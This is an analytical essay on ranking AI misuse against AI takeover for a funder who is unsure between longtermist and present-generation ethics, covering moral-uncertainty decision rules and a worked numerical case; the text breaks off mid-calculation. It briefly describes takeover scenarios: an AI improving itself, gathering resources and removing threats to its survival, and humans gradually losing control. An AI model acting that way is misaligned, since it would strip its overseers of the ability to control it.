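# Ranking AI misuse against AI takeover when unsure between longtermist and present-generation ethics

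## What are the two ethical views, and what does it mean to be unsure between them?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often have one of two dangers in mind. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example with an engineered pathogen. Takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot take back. A charitable funder, an AI laboratory or a government may worry about both, but any money it spends on reducing one danger is not available for reducing the other.

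Deciding which danger to put first depends partly on how likely each one is and how much a given sum would reduce it. It also depends on ethics, because the two dangers may differ in how much of their harm falls on people alive now and how much on people who would otherwise live later. Someone who counts only people alive now may put misuse first, while someone who also counts future people may put takeover first. Many people are unsure which of these ethical views is right but still have to set a budget.

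*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes an extreme form of each danger. Biologists may soon be able to design viruses that are both very contagious and very lethal, and a terrorist group could release one and kill so many people that humanity never recovers. This counts as AI misuse if the designers use AI to make the virus. In the takeover scenario, an AI of roughly human ability improves its own design until it far outstrips people, then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, since both help with almost any aim. In a third scenario, which starts as misuse and ends as takeover, an authoritarian leader uses AI to dominate the world, then hands power to an AI successor with his ideology built in.

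### The longtermist view

The longtermist view is that all people count equally whenever they live, so effects on the far future usually matter most. Counting people equally is a moral claim, and the priority of the far future follows from it only if very many people will live in the future and people today can affect the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version of longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. "Far future" means everything from about a hundred years on. They measure each option's expected benefits against wasting the money, using the information available at the time of the decision.

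They use existing estimates of the future's size in three scenarios, each with and without "digital life", meaning conscious AI whose welfare would matter morally.

| Where civilisation lives | Future lives, biological only | Future lives, with digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so it tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the average. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and think any reasonable figure must be higher. Because many readers will be skeptical of galactic settlement, they also run the argument at 10^18 and at 10^14. The lowest figure gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds but is still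 more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today.

A huge future is relevant to a budget only if spending can change it. Most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. On their account, the exceptions involve "persistent states", which are conditions the world stays in for a very long time once it enters them, such as extinction or permanent rule by an AI. If the world has not yet settled into such a state, changing the odds that it will enter one has effects that do not fade.

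Their estimate for AI assumes that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The spending would then cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives if the future holds 10^14 lives, or a trillion if it holds 10^24. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for near-term good, save about 0.025 lives per $100. A similar estimate for pandemics, which assumes very broad spending on health systems, gives 200 lives per $100 with 10^18 future lives but only 0.02 with 10^14, slightly worse than bednets.

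So changing the assumed size of the future, or the guesses about risk, can reverse the answer. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. They also concede that the argument fails if each year of delay makes a life count for even modestly less, merely because it comes later, though few moral philosophers accept that sort of discounting.

### The present-generation view

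On the present-generation view, only the good and harm done to people alive today count. This view is usually based on the "person-affecting" idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Human extinction would be dreadful for the roughly eight billion people it killed, so a present-generation funder has strong reason to prevent it. But the people who would have been born afterwards would never exist, so extinction could not harm them. Apart from the deaths, extinction on this approach is, as Greaves and MacAskill put it, "in itself at worst neutral".

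The person-affecting idea does not by itself imply the present-generation view. If certain people will be born whatever anyone does, a policy can make their lives worse, and then the outcome is worse for someone. But most of the difference between the two views disappears because big choices change who gets born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) gives a small-scale case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If Betty conceives now, her child will have a hard life that is still worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child with a better life. On a strict person-affecting view, conceiving now wrongs nobody, since the first child would otherwise never have lived. A major policy shifts the timing of conceptions across whole populations, and after enough generations hardly anyone alive would also have existed under the alternative.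 Applied consistently, the strict view therefore counts almost nobody in the far future.

Betty's case also counts against the strict idea, because most of us think she has some reason to wait. Greaves and MacAskill reject versions that refuse to compare outcomes containing different people. Looser versions match people in one outcome with counterparts in the other and compare how well they fare. These tend to support the longtermist position on takeover, at least where takeover leaves behind a vast population (possibly of AIs) whose lives could go well or badly. A funder can therefore have person-affecting sympathies without holding the present-generation view. She can also reach something close to the present-generation view by believing that people owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers a thousand years from now, although Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this partiality is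 strong enough to overturn their conclusion.

Read literally, the present-generation view excludes babies born next year, which few of its supporters can intend. Including children born in the next few decades would raise the count modestly, but would not add anything close to 10^14 people.

### Doubts about prediction

Some people who think future people count fully still end up with the priorities of present-generation ethics, because they doubt that anyone can tell what will help future people. Philosophers call this worry cluelessness.

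Uncertainty about long-term effects is fairly harmless in its simple form. Picking up a pen with the left hand might cause more typhoons over the next thousand years than using the right, but the evidence is the same for either hand, so it seems fair to ignore the typhoons, though this relies on a contested principle about treating symmetrical possibilities as equally likely. The harder kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Greaves's earlier work, arises when evidence points both ways and nobody knows how to weigh it. Money for AI safety might make AI safer, but it might also help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. When the stakes are enormous, a small error in either probability can reverse the conclusion about whether the money does more good than harm.

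Greaves and MacAskill raise a version of this objection against their own view. Would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages might have devoted themselves to spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without realizing that they should support science instead. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities already account for our ignorance, and that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work as likely to backfire as to succeed. To lower their estimate for AI safety spending to 0.001 lives saved per $100, well below bednets, they have to assume only 10^14 future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and that a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance. They call that combination unreasonable, but admit that the matter is contentious. The assumptions do seem too pessimistic about the value of safety spending, even by cautious standards. That answers someone who thinks the effect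 of the spending is small, but it is a much weaker reply to someone who cannot tell whether the effect is good or bad.

### Moral and empirical uncertainty

That doubter is unsure about the world, in this case about how likely takeover is, and philosophers call this empirical uncertainty. In a 2018 survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from human-level AI. Better evidence about AI systems could change that estimate a lot.

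Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, which can remain even when all the facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government that knows exactly how much a carbon tax would benefit future people and how much poorer it would leave people now living. The ministers may still not know whether to pass the tax, because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other. Similarly, a funder who knew the precise odds of AI misuse and AI takeover, and the effect of every grant, could still be unsure which risk to prioritize.

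Her credence in a view is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. She might have a credence of 0.6 in the present-generation view and 0.4 in the longtermist one. Choiceworthiness is how strongly an ethical view favours an option, on that view's own scale. MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. Some views may only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

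They use an example to show why both credences and stakes matter. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving all the drug to Anne is worth 50 on either view. Giving it all to Charlotte is worth 0 on the first view and 100 on the second. Splitting it is worth 49 on the first and 98 on the second. Splitting isn't the best option on either view, but anything else seems reckless. To see this, Susan needs to know how much is at stake on each view as well as her credence in each.

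Susan's two views are easier to compare because both measure welfare in the same units. The longtermist and present-generation views both count lives, which helps, but a funder combining them must still decide whether a life saved has the same weight under both.

She should also hesitate to round a high credence up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues point out that thoughtful, well-read people disagree about hard moral questions, and that confidence is a poor guide to being right even on questions whose answers can be checked. In the research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

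### Ranking risks and dividing a budget

Methods for handling moral uncertainty differ in whether they determine which danger matters more or how much money each should get. A funder can follow the view she finds most probable. Or she can maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each option's choiceworthiness over the views, weighted by her credence in each, and choosing the option with the highest average. Both methods rank one danger first, and if every dollar does as much good as the last, that danger gets the whole budget. Other methods can divide the budget, either by modeling a bargain between the views or by assigning part of the money to each view and spending it accordingly.

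Splitting resources between the two views has an obvious appeal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is giving away a fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They add that this rule doesn't help when a choice can't be divided. Pushing a man in front of a trolley is such a choice, and so is a laboratory's decision to release a model. A funder can divide a budget, so both sorts of method remain open to them.

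Splitting a budget between misuse and takeover doesn't prove that a funder is morally unsure. Even a convinced longtermist will start funding work on misuse if the best projects against takeover have no good use for more money.

### The case against taking moral uncertainty into account

Some philosophers think this line of inquiry is a mistake. They think what someone ought to do depends on the facts as she sees them and on which moral view is true, not on how confident she is in each view.

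Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues against the idea that people ought to act on their moral credences. If they ought to, then a person who is certain of a terrible moral view acts as she should when she follows it, and nobody can blame her. But we do blame such people, and Harman thinks we are right to. She also gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive. After listening to a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true. If he ought to hedge against grave wrongs, he should break his promise, which Harman finds absurd. Barbara, by contrast, is unsure about a fact. She thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is standing behind the target at a shooting range, and she should hold her fire because she might kill a person.

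Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, objects to the motive for playing it safe when unsure what morality requires. Suppose Martha has concluded that eating steak is permissible, but she isn't quite sure, so she orders tofu just in case. Weatherson argues that she is then moved by a concern to do whatever morality turns out to require, and no longer by anything about the cow. In his view, good people care about things like honesty or their children's welfare, and caring about rightness in the abstract is a kind of fetish. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that moral truths are accessible in principle, while other facts may not be, so ignorance of moral truths is arguably no excuse.

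The usual reply is that people who do not know the moral truth need some way to decide. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that an agent who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but does not know what that is, can only make her best attempt. A rule that depends on the truth she lacks cannot tell her what that attempt would be. He replies to the Bob case that the probabilities that matter are the ones the moral claims deserve, whatever Bob feels, and that the speaker's claim deserves roughly zero. On fetishism, MacAskill and colleagues see a false choice, since a decent person can care both about the cow and about whether she is doing wrong. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that the quality of someone's motives does not affect what she ought to do.

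The reply to the sceptics seems strongest for the kind of choice a funder faces. Neither of the two views she is unsure between resembles the speaker's, and serious people defend both. She also has no option that is certainly innocent, as eating tofu is for someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong. Weatherson mainly targets the argument that one should play safe when such an option exists, and he notes that public policy rarely offers one. A budget doesn't either, because whichever danger she favours, she may be neglecting the one that matters more. Weatherson would still tell her to ignore the moral risk. The sceptics' advice, to spend like a longtermist if future people count and to spend for the living if they don't, adds nothing to what she already knew.

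## When do the two views rank misuse and takeover differently?

A funder's uncertainty between the longtermist and present-generation views matters only when they rank misuse and takeover differently. If work on one of these dangers would save more people alive today and also do more for the future, she can fund it without deciding which view is right.

Whether the two views rank misuse and takeover differently depends on three inputs: how much a given sum would lower each risk, how many people alive today would die in each catastrophe, and how likely it is that humanity would never recover from each. The funder needs the risk reductions to rank the dangers on either view. She also needs the death tolls for the present-generation view and the chances of permanent loss for the longtermist view.

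### A worked case

The figures in this example were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and the disagreement clear, not to estimate the real risks.

Suppose a misuse catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive, and there is a 1% chance that humanity would never recover. A takeover would kill 4 billion people in expectation, for example through an even chance of killing everyone or no one, and would have a 90% chance of ending humanity's future. Suppose also that this future holds 10^14 lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

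If the funder spends her whole budget on misuse, the chance of a misuse catastrophe falls by 0.5 percentage points, say from 3% to 2.5%. If she spends it all on takeover, the chance of a takeover falls by 0.05 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.95%. Multiplying each reduction by the number of lives at stake gives the expected number of lives saved.

| Whole budget spent on | Present lives saved | Future lives saved |
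|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.005 × 800 million = 4 million | 0.005 × 0.01 × 10^14 = 5×10^9 |
| Takeover | 0.0005 × 4 billion = 2 million | 0.0005 × 0.9 × 10^14 = 4.5×10^10 |

Work on misuse is twice as good as work on takeover on the present-generation view (4 million present lives against 2 million), but work on takeover is nine times as good on the longtermist view (45 billion future lives against 5 billion). Longtermists count present lives too, but adding them to the billions of future lives makes no practical difference.

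The size of the future hardly affects the longtermist ranking, because it multiplies both figures. With 10^24 future lives, takeover work would still be nine times as good. For someone who counts present and future people equally, a future of just over 5 billion lives is enough to rank takeover first. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a funder who extended the present-generation view to everyone born in the next forty years would add roughly that many lives. The present-generation view ranks misuse first in this case only if she reads "people alive today" fairly strictly.

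### Where the views disagree

Let r be the reduction in takeover risk divided by the reduction in misuse risk for the same money. In the worked case, r is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 1/10, so each dollar reduces takeover risk a tenth as much as it would reduce misuse risk.

A takeover kills 4 billion living people and a misuse catastrophe kills 800 million, so takeover work ranks higher on the present-generation view if r is more than 1/5. A takeover has a 0.9 probability of being permanent and a misuse catastrophe has a 0.01 probability, so takeover work ranks higher on the longtermist view if r is more than 1/90.

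The two views disagree when r is between 1/90 and 1/5, as it is here. Both favour takeover work when r is above 1/5 and misuse work when it is below 1/90, so the views need to be aggregated only when r is between these values.

The edges of the zone depend on the figures assumed for deaths and permanence. One edge is the number of living people a misuse catastrophe kills divided by the number a takeover kills. The other is the chance that a misuse catastrophe is permanent divided by the chance that a takeover is. If these two ratios were equal, the views would never disagree. The zone is wide here because takeover is only somewhat deadlier than misuse but far more likely to be permanent.

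Neither edge depends on how likely the catastrophes are, though likelihood matters indirectly because nobody can remove more risk than there is. Spending can also raise r, because once the best projects against misuse are funded, the next dollar there does less good. A large funder could therefore start with both views favouring work against misuse and then find them disagreeing about the rest of her budget.

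### How large are the risks, and how far can money lower them?

Many published probabilities do not separate misuse from takeover, so a funder cannot use them to decide which to put first. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, with no breakdown by cause. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that his estimate combines failures of the AI itself with deliberate misuse by people and states.

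The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and a 3% chance from engineered pandemics. Shulman and Thornley use both figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* But an engineered pandemic could start with a laboratory accident or with terrorists who didn't use AI, so the second figure is only a rough guide to the risk from AI misuse.

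*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions, and they could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. On average, they estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell by 9 points to 12%. For AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, similar precautions lowered their estimate by 8 points to 9%.

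Dividing 8 by 9 does not give a reliable estimate of r. The result, about 0.9, would put takeover first on both views, but a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a misalignment accident on that scale is far less severe than a takeover. The experts were also imagining precautions with no stated price, and perhaps different ones for each risk, so the study does not compare reductions for equal spending. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the larger reductions reflect risks that are easier to lower or risks that started out higher.

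There is little other evidence on how likely loss of control is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They explain that loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and operate in settings that give them the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether future systems will meet all three conditions. The chapter gives no overall probability, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also calls the likelihood of catastrophic and existential AI risks uncertain.

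Misuse is easier to study, at least where it involves biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AI may already be close to matching such a team. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

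A model that does well on a test may still be unable to get a beginner through real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models of the time with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

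So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better at growing cells, 69% against 55%, though that could be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not transformed what novices could do. It is much weaker evidence about later models or people with training. It also doesn't settle how much AI raises the risk of an attack, because AI could lead more people to try.

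None of this gives a value for r, and no one has published a measurement of it. The likelihood estimates do show how much the worked case assumes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, gave a median risk of 0.8% for one caused by engineered pathogens, and biorisk experts gave 3%. To lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the budget would have to remove over 60% of the risk the superforecasters estimated, or a sixth of the risk the experts estimated. The 0.05-point reduction in takeover risk is only a hundredth of the AI researchers' 5% estimate, which may include some misuse.

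If the budget removed the same fraction of each risk instead, r would be above 1 on either set of figures, and both views would favour takeover work. To get an r of 1/10, the funder has to believe that money removes a much larger share of the misuse risk than of the takeover risk. That may well be true, since companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can pay for disease surveillance, protective equipment and vaccines. For takeover, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues describe alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) as an open scientific problem. But an unsolved problem can be either a poor use of money or a neglected area where early research does an unusual amount of good, so people who agree about every probability in this section could still disagree about r.

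### How many people alive today would die?

The figure of 800 million deaths describes an extreme case of misuse. According to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, certain advances in AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in risk gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Lowering the chance of an epidemic of that size by 0.5 percentage points would save about 7,000 lives in expectation, compared with 4 million if the epidemic would kill 800 million people. A funder who combines the probability of an ordinary epidemic with the death toll of the worst imaginable one will therefore greatly overrate misuse work.

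There seems to be no comparable estimate of expected deaths from takeover. Takeover could kill everyone, but AI systems might also take power while killing almost no one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes an AI that disempowers humanity but conserves our species, much as people conserve giant pandas. If takeover killed 400 million living people in expectation rather than 4 billion, the present-generation view would favour takeover work only when r exceeded 2. The longtermist threshold would stay at 1/90, so the two views would disagree over a much wider range of r.

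The worked case counts only lives. It leaves out the harm that losing control of the world would presumably do to people who lived through a takeover, and any injuries and poverty that a misuse catastrophe would cause among survivors. It also leaves out AI's benefits to living people, such as cures that very cautious regulation might delay. Counting these harms and benefits would change the present-generation figures.

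The present-generation view can still support a great deal of spending on both dangers. Shulman and Thornley make the case for such spending by the US government, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that its agencies use for road safety. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

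Since a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, and with the total discounted by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth buying even if we give no weight to foreigners and future people.

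The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, but they think it is cautious, and their best guess is 0.5 points. Under their other assumptions, the argument based only on benefits to living Americans would fail if the true figure were below about 0.08 points. But those assumptions are also cautious, and with less cautious ones the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

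A funder cannot tell from their argument which danger to put first. By their accounting, around $300 billion of the package would go to biological defences, many of which also help against natural pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, but they do not say how much of the risk reduction each part would provide. Still, it seems right that someone who cares only about the living has strong reasons to prevent a takeover, as long as it would kill large numbers of them and money can make it less likely. She may rank it below misuse without thinking it can be left to longtermists.

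### Would civilization recover?

The longtermist ranking depends heavily on the 1% and 90% chances of permanence. Forecasts provide a rough check for pathogens. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and the risk of extinction at 0.01%, which implies that about one catastrophe in 80 would kill everyone. The biorisk experts' figures, 3% and 1%, imply one in three. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction, which implies about one in five.

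Dividing one median by another only approximates what any individual forecaster believes, but the differences between the groups' ratios are large enough to change the answer. With the superforecasters' ratio, the longtermist threshold for r is about 1/70, and the worked case changes little. With the biorisk experts' ratio, the threshold is above 1/3, so at an r of 1/10 the longtermist view also favours misuse work. The two views stop disagreeing once the chance that a misuse catastrophe is permanent rises above 9%.

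The experts' ratio would also create a new disagreement in the opposite direction. If r were 1/4, for example, the present-generation view would favour takeover work because takeover kills more living people, but the longtermist view would favour misuse work.

Extinction forecasts probably understate the chance of a permanent catastrophe, because a civilization that collapsed might never rebuild even if some people survived. But Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many thousands of years. A longtermist who thinks recovery is uncertain could also address misuse by funding work that makes recovery more likely. Shulman and Thornley suggest refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and help to rebuild. Refuges would do little for most people alive today, so a present-generation funder would have no reason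 to prefer them to prevention.

No comparable forecasts exist for the permanence of takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an estimate with two parts. The first is the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent existential outcome. The second is the chance of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe, for example if people gradually lose influence until they cannot regain it. Leaving out the second part would be reasonable only if its probability were zero. Because a gradual takeover might kill few people, including it would raise the longtermist stakes much more than the present-generation ones.

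Takeover means that humans cannot take back control, but the future would still contain the AI systems, and what they built might be worth something. If the AI systems had lives that went well, a longtermist who thinks such lives count should not treat the whole future as lost. The 90% figure is therefore partly a moral judgement about what would come after humans. At an r of 1/10, the longtermist view would favour misuse work only if that figure fell below 10%.

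### Is survival all that matters?

The worked case also assumes that every future in which humanity survives is equally good. Longtermists have often come close to assuming this in practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people acting for the good of all should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok. According to the essay, an action can benefit the long-term future either by making an existential catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if none happens.

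The essay's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, compared with 95% with the government. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because the chance of catastrophe is its only criterion.

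Maxipok would be a good guide if almost all likely futures were either nearly worthless or about equally good. This might be true because any decent civilization would eventually work out what is best and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is right and not care. It might also be true because value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it. But a limit on how bad things can get is much less plausible, so surviving futures could still differ enormously. And if rival groups divided up space and only some used their share well, the future could fall anywhere between nearly worthless and very good.

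A defender of Maxipok can also argue that nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects, since empires and ideologies fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it for good. According to the essay, civilization is at least as likely to lock itself into some lasting arrangement this century as to go extinct.

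This matters for the worked case because lowering either risk saves only a small fraction of future lives. Takeover work saves 4.5×10^10 out of 10^14 lives, or 0.045%. If it also made the surviving future 0.045% worse, perhaps by putting one government in charge of all advanced AI, its benefit to the future would disappear. Misuse work could match takeover work by making the future about 0.04% better, for instance if the same safeguards made it harder for a would-be dictator to seize power with AI.

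Nobody can measure effects that small, and people could easily invent them to justify funding work on whichever danger they already wanted to prioritise. But because side effects are possible, it seems worth considering how a programme changes the distribution of power as well as how much risk it removes.

The view that only extinction has lasting effects does not support ranking takeover first. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that, on this view, the goal would be for the civilization that humans started to survive in some form. A pandemic that killed everyone before advanced AI systems existed would end that civilization, but an AI takeover would not, even if it killed every human, because the AI systems would carry it on.

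## What follows from maximizing expected choiceworthiness?

When the two views disagree, as they do in the worked case, the funder needs some way of combining them. MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the default rule. The rule scores each option as follows:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all views of (credence in the view × the option's choiceworthiness on that view)

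She then takes the option with the highest score.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a choice in which the stakes are higher on the less probable view. Someone could seriously harm one group of people to prevent slightly greater harm to another. She is 51% confident in a theory on which standing by is slightly wrong, and 49% confident in a theory on which causing the harm is gravely wrong. Suppose a slight wrong scores −1 and a grave one −100. Standing by then has an expected choiceworthiness of −0.51 and causing the harm has −49, so she should stand by, even though she thinks this is probably wrong.

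### Treating moral doubt like other doubt

MacAskill and Ord argue mainly by analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard advice for factual uncertainty is to weigh each possible result by its probability, which is why people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. This advice applies equally to doubts about biology and the weather, so it would be arbitrary to switch rules only for doubts about morality.

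We can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths could not have been otherwise, just as we can with mathematical claims. For example, someone who doesn't know the 1,000th digit of pi should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

People also can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know if she is missing a fact about what chickens can experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to research the source of her uncertainty at length before deciding whether to eat chicken. A funder who is unsure whether to count digital minds among future lives is in much the same position.

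The analogy does not prove that averaging is the right response to any kind of uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord say that if a more risk-averse rule turns out to be right for uncertainty about facts, people should use it for moral uncertainty too. The analogy also leaves out the need for a common scale. Someone unsure only about facts can rate every outcome on one ethical view's scale, but someone unsure between two ethical views has to find a scale that covers both.

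### Following the most probable view

My Favourite Theory is a simpler rule that does not require a common scale. The funder follows whichever view she finds most probable and ignores the rest. If she has 60% credence in the present-generation view and 40% in longtermism, she ranks misuse first.

If she follows her favourite theory, her ranking depends on how she counts views. Suppose she divides the present-generation view into three variants. One counts everyone alive today equally, another gives extra weight to the worst off, and the third counts only the people who will exist whatever she decides. If all three put misuse first and she has 20% credence in each, longtermism becomes her favourite theory at 40%, and she should switch to putting takeover first. If she then divides longtermism into a version that counts digital minds and a version that doesn't, with 20% credence in each, all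 five views tie. Her opinion about whether future people matter has not changed. MEC avoids this problem because three variants with the same scores and 20% credence each contribute exactly as much as one view with 60%.

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply that this leaves everyone with a tiny credence in their favourite. They describe Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more but hasn't settled how much more. Her credence is therefore split among 98 theories at 1% each, and she must follow utilitarianism because it has the remaining 2%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory in 2022 because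 it can recommend one series of choices when every view in which the agent has any credence ranks another series higher.

The funder could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right, adding up her credence in all the views that favour it. This rule, My Favourite Option, recommends misuse work, which has 60% of her credence, however finely she divides the views. But it still ignores stakes, and Tarsney shows in *Vive la Différence?* that this can lead to a worse outcome on every view. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three views and makes three choices. Each time, two of the views score one option at 1 and the other at 0, while the third scores them at 0 and 10, and a different view is in the minority each time. She ends up with a total of 2 on every view if she always sides with the majority, and 10 if she always sides with the minority.

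This seems to be a decisive objection to ignoring stakes, since it holds even if the three scales are unrelated. It supports MEC in particular less strongly, because bargaining among the three views could also produce the better result.

### Putting both views on one scale

MEC needs a common scale for all views, and ethical theories do not come with one. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) illustrates the problem with two theories of population value. On the Total View, a world's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the Average View, it is the average. World A has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, and world B has 16 people with an average of 25. B is better by 200 on the Total View and worse by 25 on the Average View, so with equal credence in each, MEC seems to favor B by a wide margin. But multiplying all the Average View's values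 by a million would not change how it ranks worlds, and MEC would then favor A.

The present-generation and longtermist views are easier to compare. Greaves and Ord discuss a very similar pair and suggest that the theories agree about what is valuable and disagree only about whose lives have that value. The natural proposal is to count a given benefit to a living person equally on both views. MacAskill and Ord make the same point with the example of someone unsure whether to maximize everyone's well-being or everyone's except Richard Nixon's. It is obvious how those two theories compare, because they agree about every person but one.

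Under this proposal, saving one present life scores 1 on both views, while saving one future life scores 1 on the longtermist view and 0 on the present-generation view.

### The worked case

Let p be the funder's credence in longtermism, so that 1 − p is her credence in the present-generation view. The options score as follows.

| Whole budget spent on | Score on the present-generation view | Score on the longtermist view |
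|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4×10^6 | 4×10^6 + 5×10^9 |
| Takeover | 2×10^6 | 2×10^6 + 4.5×10^10 |

Present lives count on both views, so they enter the average at full weight. Future lives count only if longtermism is true, so she multiplies them by p:

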